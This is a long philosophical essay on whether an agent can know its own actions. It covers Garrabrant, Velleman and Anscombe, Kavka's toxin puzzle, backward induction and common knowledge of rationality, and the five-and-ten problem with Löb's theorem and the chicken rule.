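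Garrabrant then asks whether an agent can know which act it takes:

1. Suppose that the agent could always do a, and could also always do b.
2. If it knew which act it takes, it could follow any policy that switches between these two according to which act it takes.
3. One such policy is to do b wherever it does a, and a wherever it doesn't. An agent following it would do a exactly where it does not do a.
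4. No agent could do that in any environment.
5. So the agent does not know which act it takes.

This policy resembles the boy's, but nobody can act against what they actually do. The boy can follow his policy because he acts against what he believes he will do, and that belief can be false.

The proof is valid, so what it shows about knowledge depends on whether the definition describes knowledge. An agent with only one available act tests this. It has only one policy, so it must pick that policy for every answer to any question. The combined policy is then that same policy, which the agent can follow. The definition therefore implies that the agent knows everything, including its own act and the number of stars in the sky. Garrabrant calls this result weird. In a comment, a reader proposes also requiring that, for any two possible answers, the agent have some policy under which it could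 act differently depending on which is true. An agent with one act then knows nothing that could have been otherwise. But a paralysed patient who hears rain on the window knows that it is raining, even if she can do nothing in response.

The definition also makes knowledge depend on what the agent could bring itself to do. Suppose a gatekeeper recognises every enemy on sight. He could keep the gate open all day or shut all day, but he could never bring himself to open it to enemies and shut it against friends. That is one of the combined policies, so he doesn't know who his enemies are by this definition. Garrabrant mentions that an agent could lose knowledge in this way by committing not to follow certain policies.

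Extra options can have the same effect. A passenger might have time to find out which platform her train leaves from or whether it is late, but not both. If she could look up only the platform, she would count as knowing it, because she could do one thing if it is platform 1 and another if it is platform 2. If she could look up either, she would not count as knowing the platform, because knowing it would require her to be able to act on the delay when the train is at platform 1, for example, and she has no time to look up both.

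Garrabrant's definition is therefore a poor account of ordinary knowledge, but it does describe something a person needs while deciding. She can freely take a fact into account if she could respond to it in any way, which isn't true of her own act. The walker at the fork can use the plan she made at breakfast, because she could decide to follow it or to do the opposite, but she can't decide to do the opposite of what she does at noon. In reply to a comment, Garrabrant says the definition comes closer to explaining why someone who knows what she will do has already decided.

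But the definition doesn't explain how she then knows it. If she could still turn right after deciding, the proof applies and she doesn't know that she will turn left. If she could now only turn left, she knows that she will, but only in the way that she knows the number of stars. Garrabrant admits to being confused about the word "could". To say what the walker knows once she has decided, we need an account of how deciding gives her knowledge.

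### Making a belief true by adopting it

David Velleman offered such an account in *Epistemic Freedom* (1989). He argued that people want to understand what they are doing, so they tend to do what they expect to do. A woman leaving her house may tell herself either that she is going to the library or that she is going to the market. She will go wherever she expects to go, so she would be right to believe either, but not both. Unlike an onlooker, she doesn't have to go by the evidence about her habits. Velleman held that an intention is a belief of this sort. He thought that people mistake this freedom to believe for a freedom from causes, though they would be free to believe in this way even if everything they did were causally determined.

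The obvious objection is that she has no evidence for either belief before she adopts it. Antill (2016) explains the difficulty in *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*. If she knows that either belief would make itself true, she knows that she will be right whatever she believes, but this gives her no reason to believe one thing rather than the other. Once she believes that she is going to the library, she has excellent evidence that she will, but she can't use that evidence to arrive at the belief. If she adopts it because she would like to go, she seems to be engaged in wishful thinking.

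Antill answers that a belief can look attractive in two ways. Holding it may be useful, as when a millionaire offers to pay someone for believing it. Or what the person believes may itself be good, as when she believes she will go to the library and the library has the book she needs. Antill agrees that a belief's usefulness is no reason to think it true. But if whether she goes to the library depends on what she concludes, the merits of going can determine whether she goes, and so they can be reasons to believe that she will.

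Her belief can also be safe without earlier evidence for it, like the belief of the walker who was torn between lunch and the lake but always does what she has decided. But safety isn't enough for knowledge. If Bob gets across his chasm only because he is sure he will, but doesn't realize that his confidence is helping him, he seems lucky to be right. The woman on her doorstep, by contrast, understands that where she goes is up to her.

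The belief also may not come before the decision. According to *Are agent-action-dependent beliefs underdetermined by external reality?*, a person who believes she will go to the beach normally does so because she has decided to go. If so, the decision is her evidence, and she isn't guilty of wishful thinking. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, also allows that a person may believe she will act on an intention once she has formed it. He insists only that this belief played no part in forming the intention.

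### The shopping list

Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), imagined a man who goes round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If everything goes well, the two lists match. If the man has butter on his list but comes home with margarine, his mistake is in what he did, and it would be absurd to correct it by changing the list. If the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record.

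Anscombe thought that a person's knowledge of what he is intentionally doing is like the first list. The shopper doesn't find out by observation that he is buying butter, as the detective does. She called this *practical knowledge* and, borrowing a phrase from Thomas Aquinas, said that it is "the cause of what it understands".

If the man picks up margarine by mistake, did he still know that he was buying butter? Anscombe raised this difficulty by imagining that she was writing on a blackboard without looking. If the chalk failed to mark, her supposed knowledge of what she was writing would have been just the same. She admitted that it would be an odd sort of knowledge if she could have it even when what she knew was false.

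Her remark about where the mistake lies doesn't remove the difficulty. It implies that the man should correct the contents of his basket. But suppose his wife telephones while he is paying and asks what he has bought. If he says "butter", his answer is false, whatever is on the list. Knowledge is factive, so he doesn't know that he has bought butter.

He knew what he meant to buy. While walking to the dairy shelf, he may also have known that he was going to get butter, in the sense in which a woman can be crossing the road even though a bus knocks her down halfway. So a failed intention can come with knowledge of what the person was in the middle of doing, but not with knowledge that he did it.

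In an example from Donald Davidson, a man writes heavily on a pad, intending to make ten carbon copies at once. He has no confidence that the pressure is reaching the tenth sheet, but all ten copies are legible. Davidson thought the man made ten copies intentionally without believing that he was making them. If so, a person can do something intentionally without knowing that he is doing it, and an intention isn't always a belief that one will succeed.

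In 2008 Kieran Setiya proposed a weaker claim that allows for this. On this view, someone who does a thing intentionally must believe that he is doing it, be more confident of it than he would otherwise be, or do it by doing other things that meet one of these conditions. The copier makes his copies by pressing hard, and he believes that he is pressing hard. Setiya answered the objection about evidence by arguing that someone who knows how to do something may be entitled to believe he is doing it once he forms the intention to do it, even if he had no evidence beforehand that he would.

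That seems right about a patient recovering from paralysis in one hand. The hand is still numb and under a blanket, and he decides to clench it. Even if it clenches, he doesn't know this until he looks, because he doesn't know whether he has regained the ability. Someone with a healthy hand would know at once. But a person can know how to do something without knowing that she will still want to do it tomorrow.

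### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka invented a puzzle about this in 1983, with a prize of a million dollars. In Spohn's version, a scientist offers a woman $10,000 one evening if, by midnight, she intends to drink a glass of toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect whether she has the intention. If she does, she will get the money whether or not she then drinks.

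She would gladly be ill for a few hours in return for $10,000. But by noon the scanner has already given its result, and drinking will only make her ill. She can foresee this the evening before, so she expects she won't drink. It seems she can't intend to do what she is sure she won't do, so she doesn't get the money. For the same reason, Parfit's traveller could not decide to pay the driver.

The puzzle shows a limit to Velleman's freedom. If believing that she will drink would lead the woman to drink, she could adopt that belief and collect the money. But if she would reconsider at noon and put the glass down, the belief would be false, however sincerely she held it at midnight. She also differs from the man with the carbon paper, who only doubts that he will succeed, because she is sure that she won't even try.

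Spohn used to hold that a decision model should give the agent's acts no probabilities, and so should treat them as having no causes within the model. On this view, there is no connection between drinking at noon and what the scanner detects at midnight, and the agent should not drink. In 2012 Spohn argued that such a model leaves out the agent's decision, which is a cause of the drinking and may also be a cause of what the scanner detects.

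It then matters when she decides. Suppose that being ill is as bad for her as losing $500. If she decides at noon, her decision can't affect the scanner, so drinking just leaves her the equivalent of $500 worse off. If she decides before midnight, a decision to drink causes both the scanner's result and the drinking, and is worth $10,000 − $500 = $9,500, while a decision not to drink is worth nothing. So she should decide before midnight to drink, and carry out that decision at noon. Drinking at noon doesn't change the scanner's earlier result, since the two are linked only by the decision that caused both.

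Spohn compares a story in which smoking is harmless but the desire to smoke causes lung cancer. Anyone who knew this would have good reason not to have the desire, and so not to smoke.

This solution depends on Spohn's sense of being decided. A woman who is decided in this sense intends to stick to her decision until she acts on it, refuses to reconsider it, and doesn't entertain the thought that she might. If she can do this, her belief at midnight that she will drink can be knowledge, because it rests on a decision she will carry out. At noon she will still be able to put the glass down and save herself some discomfort. Critics may ask why it would be rational for her not to, as they ask about the traveller at the cash machine. But if she is the sort of person who doesn't reconsider, she can know at midnight that she won't put it down.

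Other people can't decide in this way. A man who has never kept a resolution once it stopped being worth his while may sincerely tell the scientist that he will drink. By Spohn's standard he still hasn't decided to drink, so he gets no money if the scanner works.

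## What players know about moves that are never reached

Players in a game have to work out what others would do, sometimes on a turn that is never reached. This differs from the toxin puzzle, where the woman has to work out at midnight what she herself will do at noon.

Suppose that Ann moves first, then Bob, then Ann again, and whoever has the turn can either stop the game or let it go on. Pacuit and Roy (2012), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, a set of lecture slides, use these payoffs:

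| | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann stops at her first turn** | 2 | 1 |
| **Bob stops** | 1 | 6 |
| **Ann stops at her last turn** | 7 | 5 |
| **Nobody stops** | 6 | 6 |

### Working back from the end

Game theorists solve such games by *backward induction*, which starts with the last turn. If Ann gets her last turn, she will stop, because stopping gives her 7 and going on gives her 6. Bob can foresee this, so if he gets his turn, he will stop and get 6 rather than go on and get 5. Ann can foresee that too, so she stops at once and gets 2 rather than go on and get 1. Bob gets 1, although both would have got 6 if nobody had stopped.

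Ann's reason for stopping depends on what would happen at two turns that are never reached, Bob's and her own last. If Bob would have let the game go on, she should have done so too. And if she would have gone on at her last turn, Bob would have had no reason to stop at his. A *strategy* therefore has to cover such turns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) defines it as a plan that covers all of a player's turns, even those that the plan itself rules out. Ann's strategy is to stop at her first turn and also at her last, even though stopping at the first means she never reaches the last.

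Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole once suggested that events with probability zero don't matter in an ordinary decision, whereas in a game it matters what would happen if a player did something she won't do. Stalnaker (1996) replied in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* that any such contrast comes from how people have formulated decision theory and game theory, not from the situations themselves. The hitchhiker's case supports him, since what she would do in town matters even if she never gets there.

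### Can everyone know that everyone is rational?

The argument that Ann will stop at once assumes that Bob knows she is rational, since otherwise he could not predict her last move. It also assumes that Ann knows that Bob is rational and that he knows she is. Longer games require more layers of such knowledge, so theorists usually assume that the players' rationality is *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of the idea in 1969, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*.

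Cristina Bicchieri and Philip Reny argued in 1988 that one more layer of knowledge undermines the reasoning. If Bob also knows what Ann knows about him, he can work out that she will stop at once and he will never get his turn. If he did get it, he would have to conclude that Ann was irrational, or that she did not know what he thought she knew. So he cannot know both that their rationality is common knowledge and that it is his turn. Reny later argued that rationality can be common knowledge only in games where play by backward induction reaches every possible turn.

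Bob's turn never comes, so he never has to know both things. But he still needs a plan for that turn, and adding "it is my turn" to everything he knows would produce a contradiction. Parfit's traveller had the same problem when he supposed that he paid. To make the plan, Bob has to give up something he knows, and the assumption of common knowledge does not determine what.

Theorists have drawn different conclusions from this. *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, a survey by Dekel and Gul, lists some who thought the standard models incomplete and others who thought common knowledge of rationality problematic or inconsistent in such games. Robert Aumann, by contrast, thought common knowledge of rationality implies backward induction.

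### Aumann's theorem

Aumann's 1995 theorem applies to finite games in which the players move in turn, see every earlier move, and no player gets the same payoff from two different endings. (Bob's two 6s break the last condition, but backward induction doesn't require comparing them.) If the players' rationality is common knowledge in such a game, they reach the backward-induction outcome.

Aumann represented knowledge with a set of *states*, each of which specifies every player's strategy. As *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) explains, the model divides the states, for each player, into groups of states she cannot tell apart. She knows only what is true in every state in her group. The actual state is always in that group, so whatever she knows is true. She counts as rational at a turn if she knows of no other strategy that would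 get her more from that point on.

Aumann required *substantive rationality*, which means being rational at every turn a player could have, including those she never gets. The effect of this is easier to see in another game, which Halpern used to compare Aumann's theorem with Stalnaker's objection to it. The order of moves is the same, but the payoffs are different:

| | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
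| **Ann stops at her first turn** | 2 | 2 |
| **Bob stops** | 1 | 1 |
| **Ann stops at her last turn** | 0 | 0 |
| **Nobody stops** | 3 | 3 |

Ann would go on at her last turn, because 3 is more than 0. Bob can foresee this, so he would go on to get 3 rather than 1. Ann can foresee that too, so she goes on to get 3 rather than 2. The backward induction path now includes every turn, so rationality can be common knowledge even by Reny's standard.

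The model of this game has five states:

| State | Ann's first turn | Bob's turn | Ann's last turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Stop | Stop | Go on |
| **2** | Go on | Stop | Go on |
| **3** | Go on | Stop | Stop |
| **4** | Go on | Go on | Go on |
| **5** | Go on | Go on | Stop |

Ann always knows which state is actual. Bob does too, except that he can't tell state 2 from state 3. State 4 is the one in which both players follow backward induction.

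In state 1, Ann stops at once and each player gets 2. Both know the state, so it is common knowledge that Bob would stop if he got his turn, and that Ann would go on if she got her last turn. Ann's choice is sensible, because Bob would have stopped and left her with 1. But Bob is irrational by Aumann's standard, because he plans to stop and get 1 although he knows that if he went on, Ann would too, and he would get 3. So rationality is not common knowledge in state 1, and the state is not a counterexample to the theorem.

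It may seem harsh to call Bob irrational when he never moves. Bonanno, an economist who has also studied backward induction, uses a much weaker standard, material rationality, which concerns only the moves that players actually make. By this standard both players are rational in state 1, and this is common knowledge. But Bob meets it too easily, because he never moves, much as a material conditional is true whenever its if-clause is false. He would meet it whatever he planned to do on his turn. To assess his plan, we need to know what he would be entitled to think of Ann if she unexpectedly let the game go on.

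### What would Bob think of Ann?

Aumann assessed Bob's plan by what Bob actually knows. In state 1, Bob knows that Ann would go on at her last turn. Stalnaker objected that Bob might not know this if he got his turn.

Knowledge is factive, so Bob can know that Ann is rational only if she is. In state 1 she is rational and he knows it. If she had let the game go on, still knowing that Bob would stop, she would have given up 2 points for 1. She would then have been irrational, so Bob would not have known that she was rational. His actual knowledge does not determine what he would have believed about her instead. He might reasonably have thought that someone who had just given up one point could also give up three.

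In Pacuit and Roy's version of the model, the closest state to state 1 in which Bob gets his turn is state 2. There he can't rule out state 3, in which Ann would stop at her last turn and leave him with nothing, so he doesn't know that going on would get him more than stopping. His plan to stop is therefore rational. The closest state in which Ann gets her last turn is state 4, and there she rationally goes on. If we assess each plan by what the player would know on reaching that turn, both players are rational in state 1, and this is common knowledge because both know the state. Yet they get 2 each instead of the 3 that backward induction would give them.

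A defender of Aumann might reply that Bob can't lose his knowledge so easily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that game theorists often use "knowledge", for want of a better word, to mean an attitude that no new information could change. If Bob knows in this sense that Ann will be rational, he will go on believing it whatever she does.

But then it is hard to see how Bob could have such knowledge of another person. Stalnaker considers models in which no player has a false belief in any possible world, so no player could have a belief to revise. The players would all be "Cartesian skeptics", certain only of necessary truths and of their own states of mind. Bob could then be certain that Ann was rational only if it were impossible for her to be irrational, which is a strange thing to assume about someone who can make a bad move.

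Stalnaker's own models allow players to have false beliefs, and specify how each player would revise them. Each player ranks the worlds that his beliefs rule out. If he learns something he did not expect, he comes to believe whatever is true in all the highest-ranked worlds consistent with it. Suppose Bob believes that Ann will stop at once. Among the worlds where she doesn't, he may give the same rank to those where she would go on at her last turn and those where she would stop then. If she doesn't stop at once, he won't know which to expect. If he instead gives a higher rank to the worlds where she would go on, he will expect her to go on. His present belief that she is rational doesn't determine this ranking.

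### The assumption that separates the two results

At a conference round table in 1998, game theorists and philosophers debated whether common knowledge of rationality implies backward induction. Halpern recalls in *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* (2001) that Aumann stated a theorem there. The paper shows how both sides could be right. Both could define a rational player as one who would act rationally at any turn she might get, but they interpret "would" differently.

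To compare the two interpretations, Halpern used a variant of Stalnaker's model that was as close to Aumann's as possible. It includes a function that returns, for any state and any turn, the closest state in which play gets that far. This function has to meet three conditions:

- Play reaches the turn in the state that the function returns.
- If play already reaches the turn in the actual state, the function returns the actual state.
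- The strategies in the two states agree about everything from that turn onward.

These conditions allow the outcome in state 1. The last of them keeps Ann's and Bob's later plans the same but allows Bob to become less certain of Ann's. Halpern then considered a fourth condition, which requires that if a player would consider some course of later play possible once a given turn was reached, he must already consider it possible that play would continue that way from that turn. Halpern proved that with this condition added, common knowledge of rationality in Stalnaker's sense implies backward induction.

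State 1 breaks the fourth condition. If Bob got his turn, he would consider it possible that Ann would stop at her last turn, though he actually knows that she would not. Aumann's theorem corresponds to the special case in which players' beliefs about later play become neither more nor less certain when they unexpectedly get a turn. His result requires Bob's opinion of Ann's later moves to stay the same after her unexpected move. Stalnaker sees no reason why it must, but he and Aumann don't disagree about any step in a proof.

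Whether Bob should keep this belief depends on why he thinks she moved as she did. He might think her hand slipped, an idea Reinhard Selten used in his work on such games. If slips are rare and independent, Bob can infer almost nothing about her next move from this one, and he should go on as before. If he thinks she doesn't understand the game, he has reason to worry about her last turn.

Bob would need serious doubts about Ann for stopping to make sense. If q is the probability that Ann would go on at her last turn, Bob expects 3q from going on and 1 from stopping, so he should stop only if q is below ⅓. The model leaves this out because it counts Bob as rational as long as he doesn't know that going on is better, and even a slight doubt about Ann keeps him from knowing that. With probabilities added, Stalnaker's case works only if Bob would give a probability greater than ⅔ to Ann choosing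 0 over 3. That is a low opinion to form of her after a single odd move, although the assumption that he now knows she is rational doesn't rule it out.

Bob might also find a better explanation for Ann's going on. In state 1, Ann is rational and knows that Bob would stop. If she goes on, he must give up at least one of those beliefs about her. In the five-state model he gives up the belief that she is rational, since she knows his plan in both states that he then considers possible. But she would have had good reason to go on if she had expected him to do the same, so Bob could keep believing that she was rational and conclude that she had misjudged him. He would then expect her to go on at her last turn, so he should go on too.

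Many theorists now assume that players interpret surprises in this way. According to Pacuit and Roy, the dominant view is that backward induction follows if the players are rational and have common *strong belief* in each other's rationality. A player keeps a strong belief until she learns something that contradicts it. If Ann goes on at her first turn, that does not contradict her rationality, so Bob still believes she is rational. If Ann can foresee this, she goes on and they both get 3. Strong belief is a plausible assumption about how people interpret each other, but it goes beyond what they know about the moves they will actually make.

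### Hypothetical knowledge

In state 1, Bob knows that he will not get his turn. Every material conditional that begins "if I get my turn" is therefore true, so these conditionals don't help him plan. He needs to ask what he would know about Ann if he got his turn.

The economist Dov Samet introduced a way to represent this *hypothetical knowledge* in 1996. The usual models represent a player's information as the group of states she can't tell apart. As Halpern describes it, Samet added a rule that takes a player from one such group to another under a given hypothesis.

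Bob's information in state 1 is the group {1}, since he knows which state is actual. The hypothesis that he gets his turn is false in state 1, so the rule has to take him to another group, and in the model above the natural one is {2, 3}. He hypothetically knows whatever is true in both of those states. This includes that Ann lets the game go on at her first turn and that Bob stops, since both are true in states 2 and 3. But Ann goes on at her last turn in state 2 and stops at it in state 3, so he does not hypothetically know which she would do. He actually knows that she would go on, but he would not have known it if he had got his turn.

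In a model where Bob can tell state 2 from state 3, the same hypothesis can take him from {1} to {2}. He then hypothetically knows that Ann would go on at her last turn, so his plan to stop is irrational. His actual knowledge is the same in both models, because in state 1 he knows exactly which state he is in. So two players can agree about everything that will happen and everything each of them now knows, and still differ in what they would know after a surprise.

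Halpern showed that functions which return the closest state can serve the same purpose as Samet's rule. But Samet's version makes it especially clear that we must add hypothetical knowledge to a description of what players know, because we cannot work it out from the rest of the description.

### Players who can see through each other

In all these models, Bob's beliefs about Ann may change if she makes a different move, but his strategy does not. He plans to stop in state 1, and he still plans to stop in state 2. This is sometimes unrealistic, because a player who changes her mind may reveal this before the others act.

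*Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2018) gives the example of two firms that must each decide whether to cooperate with the other or sue it. Suppose a firm gains 1 by suing, whatever the other firm does, and loses 20 if the other firm sues it. If neither firm's choice can affect the other's, both will sue, and each will lose 19.

But each firm has to discuss its decision with its board, and boards leak. Suppose each firm believes that the other will cooperate unless it learns of a plan to sue, in which case it will sue as well. If each thinks that such a plan would leak with probability 0.1, it expects to get

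1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1

by suing, and 0 by cooperating. So both cooperate. More generally, a firm with these beliefs should cooperate if the penalty times the probability of a leak is greater than the gain from suing.

Halpern and Pass call such players *translucent*. Individuals can be translucent too. Someone who plans to cheat may fear that guilt will show in her face. The hitchhiker is translucent to the driver, because if her policy had been to pay, he would probably have seen this and taken her to town.

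In the formal model, the closest state in which a player switches to another strategy may be one where the other players switch as well. She is rational if, given her beliefs about where each switch would lead, no switch would be better for her than keeping her strategy. Halpern and Pass replace common knowledge of rationality with *common counterfactual belief of rationality*. This holds if everyone is rational, everyone believes that all the others would still be rational if she switched strategies, everyone believes that this too would still be true if she switched, and so on. It does not require a player to believe that she herself would be rational after switching, because she may be considering a foolish strategy in order to reject it.

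Their main result identifies the strategies that are compatible with this condition. One strategy *minimax dominates* another if the worst result it could bring is better than the best result the other could bring:

worst payoff from σ′ > best payoff from σ.

If we remove every strategy that another strategy dominates in this way, and repeat this on the smaller game until there are none left to remove, the remaining strategies are exactly those compatible with common counterfactual belief of rationality.

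Cooperation passes this test in the firms' game. A firm that cooperates gets at most 0, and one that sues could get −19, so suing does not minimax dominate cooperating. If the penalty were only 0.5, a firm would get at least 0.5 by suing and still at most 0 by cooperating, so cooperation would fail the test however likely leaks were.

Halpern and Pass also consider the case in which a player's switch never changes the others' strategies or beliefs. Common counterfactual belief of rationality then allows only *rationalizable* strategies, the usual ones for players who commonly believe that everyone is rational. Both firms must then sue, even with the penalty at 20. So whether the players can cooperate depends on what they think would happen if one of them did something else, as well as on their rationality. If neither firm sues, neither finds out whether the other would have retaliated.

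The model also distinguishes between what a player now believes would happen if she switched strategies and what she would believe after switching. In Halpern and Pass's example, a player with a conservative strategy considers a reckless one. She may think it would probably turn out badly. If she had adopted it, she might have been in a reckless frame of mind and thought it would probably turn out well. She has to decide using her current beliefs, even if she knows they would have been different had she switched.

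### What Bob would have got wrong

In state 1, before the game starts, Bob believes that Ann will stop at once, that she is rational, and that she would go on if she got her last turn. All three beliefs are true, and in the model they count as knowledge.

If she had gone on, as in state 2, and Bob had begun the game with the same beliefs, his belief that she would stop at once would have been false. His belief that she was rational would also have been false, because she would have gone on while knowing that he would stop. His belief about her last turn would still have been true, but he would no longer have been sure of it after seeing her first move, so he would have lost that knowledge without having been wrong about it.

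As with Parfit's traveller, this gives no reason to deny that Bob knows these things in state 1, where they are true. But he can't simply rely on this knowledge when he plans for his turn, because if his turn came, some of it would be false and he would doubt the rest.

Tarbush fits both facts into a single model. A woman takes an umbrella when it is very sunny, for shade, and when it is raining heavily, and in both cases she knows which it is. Tarbush adds counterfactual states in which the weather is the same but the woman can't tell whether it is sunny or raining. In these states she still considers only the original states possible, and in each of those she knows what the weather is. So in every state she believes that she knows whether it is sunny or raining. This belief is knowledge in the original states and false in the counterfactual ones.

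## Reasoning about an option one has proved one will not take

Bob had trouble planning for a turn he knew he would never get, because some of what he knew would have been false if the turn had come. An agent that knows its own program can have the same trouble even without another player. It may prove that it will not take an option before it has worked out what the option is worth. If it then supposes that it takes the option, the supposition contradicts something it has proved, and anything follows from a contradiction.

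### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose that an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and wants as much money as it can get. It has the text of its own program, and of a program for its surroundings that pays out whichever bill it takes. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, describes how such an agent could choose, using a model by Vladimir Slepnev. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which evaluates a policy by supposing that the agent's program follows it.) For each bill, the agent looks for a proof of a statement of the form

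the agent takes this bill → the agent gets u,

and then it takes the bill with the higher u. The arrow is the material conditional. The agent's proofs are in Peano arithmetic, or PA, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers that can also prove things about programs.

PA easily proves that this agent gets $5 if it takes the $5 and $10 if it takes the $10. But if the agent in fact takes the $5, then "the agent takes the $10 → the agent gets $0" is also true, because its if-clause is false. If PA proves this conditional too, and the agent finds that proof first, the agent will compare $5 with $0 and take the $5. A provable conditional that is true only because the agent does not take the option is a *spurious counterfactual*.

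This looks circular. The conditional is true only because the agent leaves the $10, and the agent leaves the $10 only because it has proved the conditional. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that the agent can still prove the conditional.

### Löb's theorem

Write □P for "PA proves P". (In the argument about the walker, the same symbol meant "necessarily".) According to Löb's theorem,

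if PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

The statement □P → P means that if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves P, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this statement only if it can prove P, even though accepting the statement for every P only amounts to trusting PA. For example, if P is "0 = 1", then □P → P means that PA does not prove 0 = 1, and therefore that PA is consistent. So if PA proved its own consistency, it would also prove that 0 = 1.

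To prove the theorem, suppose that PA proves □P → P. A standard construction gives a sentence S that PA proves equivalent to "if PA proves S, then P".

1. If PA proves S, then PA also proves that it proves S.
2. Since S amounts to "if PA proves S, then P", PA can put these two results together and prove P.
3. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves that if S is provable, P is provable.
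4. PA also proves □P → P, so it proves that if S is provable, then P.
5. That conditional is S. So PA has proved S, and by steps 1 and 2 it proves P.

The statement □P → P has the same form as factivity, with "PA proves" in place of "she knows". *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the usual logics of knowledge become inconsistent when an agent can form sentences like S about its own knowledge. These logics assume that an agent knows the consequences of what it knows, knows that it knows it, and knows whatever the logic proves. Together with sentences like S, these assumptions make Löb's theorem apply to the agent's knowledge. A logic that also includes factivity for every claim then proves every claim, including contradictions. According to the paper, which offers two replacements, most models of agents in game theory and philosophy rely on logics with this fault. Factivity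 may still be true, just as everything PA proves may well be true although PA can't prove that it is.

### How the agent ends up with $5

Let F be "the agent takes the $5" and T be "the agent takes the $10". PA proves every line of Benson-Tilsen's derivation, which is slightly shortened here. Asterisks mark the two steps that require the agent to know the order in which it searches for proofs.

1. F → the agent gets $5. This follows from the program that pays out the money.
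2. □(F → the agent gets $5). PA can check the proof of line 1.
3. \* The agent finds a proof of line 1.
4. □F → □(not T). The agent can't take both bills.
5. □F → □(T → the agent gets $0). If PA proves that T is false, it also proves every conditional that begins with T.
6. \* □F → the agent finds a proof that T → the agent gets $0.
7. □F → F. If F is provable, then by lines 3 and 6 the agent compares $5 with $0 and takes the $5.
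8. F. This follows from line 7 by Löb's theorem.

So PA proves that the agent takes the $5. If PA is *sound*, meaning that it proves only truths, the agent does take it.

The steps with asterisks go from "there is a proof" to "the agent finds it". For line 6, the agent has to know that if PA proves that taking the $10 yields $0, it will find that proof before any proof of a different amount. This can't hold for every agent and every amount, because a parallel derivation would then prove that the agent takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

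Benson-Tilsen makes the search order explicit by giving the agent a list of possible payoffs for each bill and an imaginary oracle that answers whether PA can prove a given statement. The agent goes down each list and stops at the first payoff that PA can prove. Suppose its list for the $5 bill starts with $5. The agent then takes the $5 if its list for the $10 bill starts with $0, and the $10 if that list starts with $10.

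Some agents fail without knowing their search order. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that takes the $5 if it finds a proof that the $5 would bring more than the $10, and otherwise takes the $10. Let P be the statement that the agent gets $5 if it takes the $5 and $0 if it takes the $10. If PA proves P, an agent that searches for long enough will find a proof and take the $5, which makes P true. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves P. So the agent takes the $5 if it has enough time to find the proof, although it would have taken the $10 with less time.

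Demski and Garrabrant admit that they built this agent lopsidedly, since a proof can only lead it to take the $5. An agent that looked for short proofs first, and took whichever bill they showed to be the better choice, would take the $10 in this simple case. But if a more complicated program paid out the same amounts, the straightforward proofs would be longer and the spurious ones only slightly longer, so the agent could find a spurious one first.

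### A belief that the agent's choice protects

The agent who takes the $5 has a valid proof that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing. Read as a material conditional, this conclusion is true because the agent doesn't take the $10, and the agent can know it. But the agent would have had $10 if it had taken the $10, so the counterfactual reading is false. Since only truths can be known, the agent doesn't know that it would have got nothing, and it is mistaken to choose as if it did.

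On the material reading, the belief is also self-fulfilling, because it leads the agent to take the $5, which makes the belief true. Taking the $5 doesn't make the counterfactual true, but the agent could discover the difference only by taking the $10, which it won't do as long as it relies on its proof. More thought won't help either, because the proof is valid. The walker at the fork did find out that something was wrong, because she turned right when she relied on her belief that she would turn left.

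People don't seem to get stuck like this. Demski and Garrabrant imagine asking someone who knows she will take the $10 what would happen if she took the $5. She might give an absurd answer, such as that she would have to be blind to do it. This does no harm, because she is right to take the $10 anyway. The agent's absurd prediction does harm because it is about the better bill.

Using probabilities instead of proofs doesn't remove the difficulty. If the agent is certain that it won't take the $10, the probability that it gets $10 given that it takes the $10 is

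P(takes the $10 and gets $10) / P(takes the $10) = 0/0,

which is undefined. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) raises this problem about a proposal to ask an AI system what would happen if its answer had no influence on the world, so that its forecasts could not fulfil themselves. If the supposition contradicts the data that the system learned from, any answer could appear valid.

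No real agent can be certain that its hardware will work, but Demski and Garrabrant argue that this doubt does not solve the problem. Their example is an agent that almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It would then be insane and would probably do other harmful things, so it expects going right to be disastrous and goes left. Its probabilities are well defined and may even be accurate, but it needed to know what would happen if it went right with its circuits intact. If it goes left only because of this reasoning, it has made a mistake.

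### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov proposed a remedy called "playing chicken with the universe", or the *chicken rule*. Before comparing the bills, the agent checks, for each bill, whether PA can prove that the agent will not take it. If so, the agent takes that bill at once.

It sounds reckless, but if PA is sound, the agent never has to carry it out:

1. Suppose PA proved that the agent will not take the $10.
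2. By the chicken rule, the agent would then take the $10.
3. PA would have proved something false, which a sound system never does.
4. So PA does not prove that the agent will not take the $10.

The same argument applies to the $5 and also rules out the spurious counterfactuals. PA proves that the agent gets $10 if it takes the $10. If PA also proved that the agent gets $0 if it takes the $10, PA would prove that the agent doesn't take the $10, which it can't. So the agent finds only the correct payoffs and takes the $10.

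An agent can get the same effect from its search order. Suppose that for each option it first asks the oracle whether PA can prove that the option would bring an infinite payoff. PA could prove this only about an option that it had proved the agent won't take. The agent would then choose such an option, and PA would again have proved something false. Benson-Tilsen showed that in this model a search order guarantees the best outcome only if it starts every option's list with an infinite payoff, or with the best possible payoff if there is one. If any list starts lower, the agent misses the best option in some environments, as it missed the $10 when that option's list started with $0. The proof assumes that payoffs depend only on what the agent does, and that PA can prove what each option would bring.

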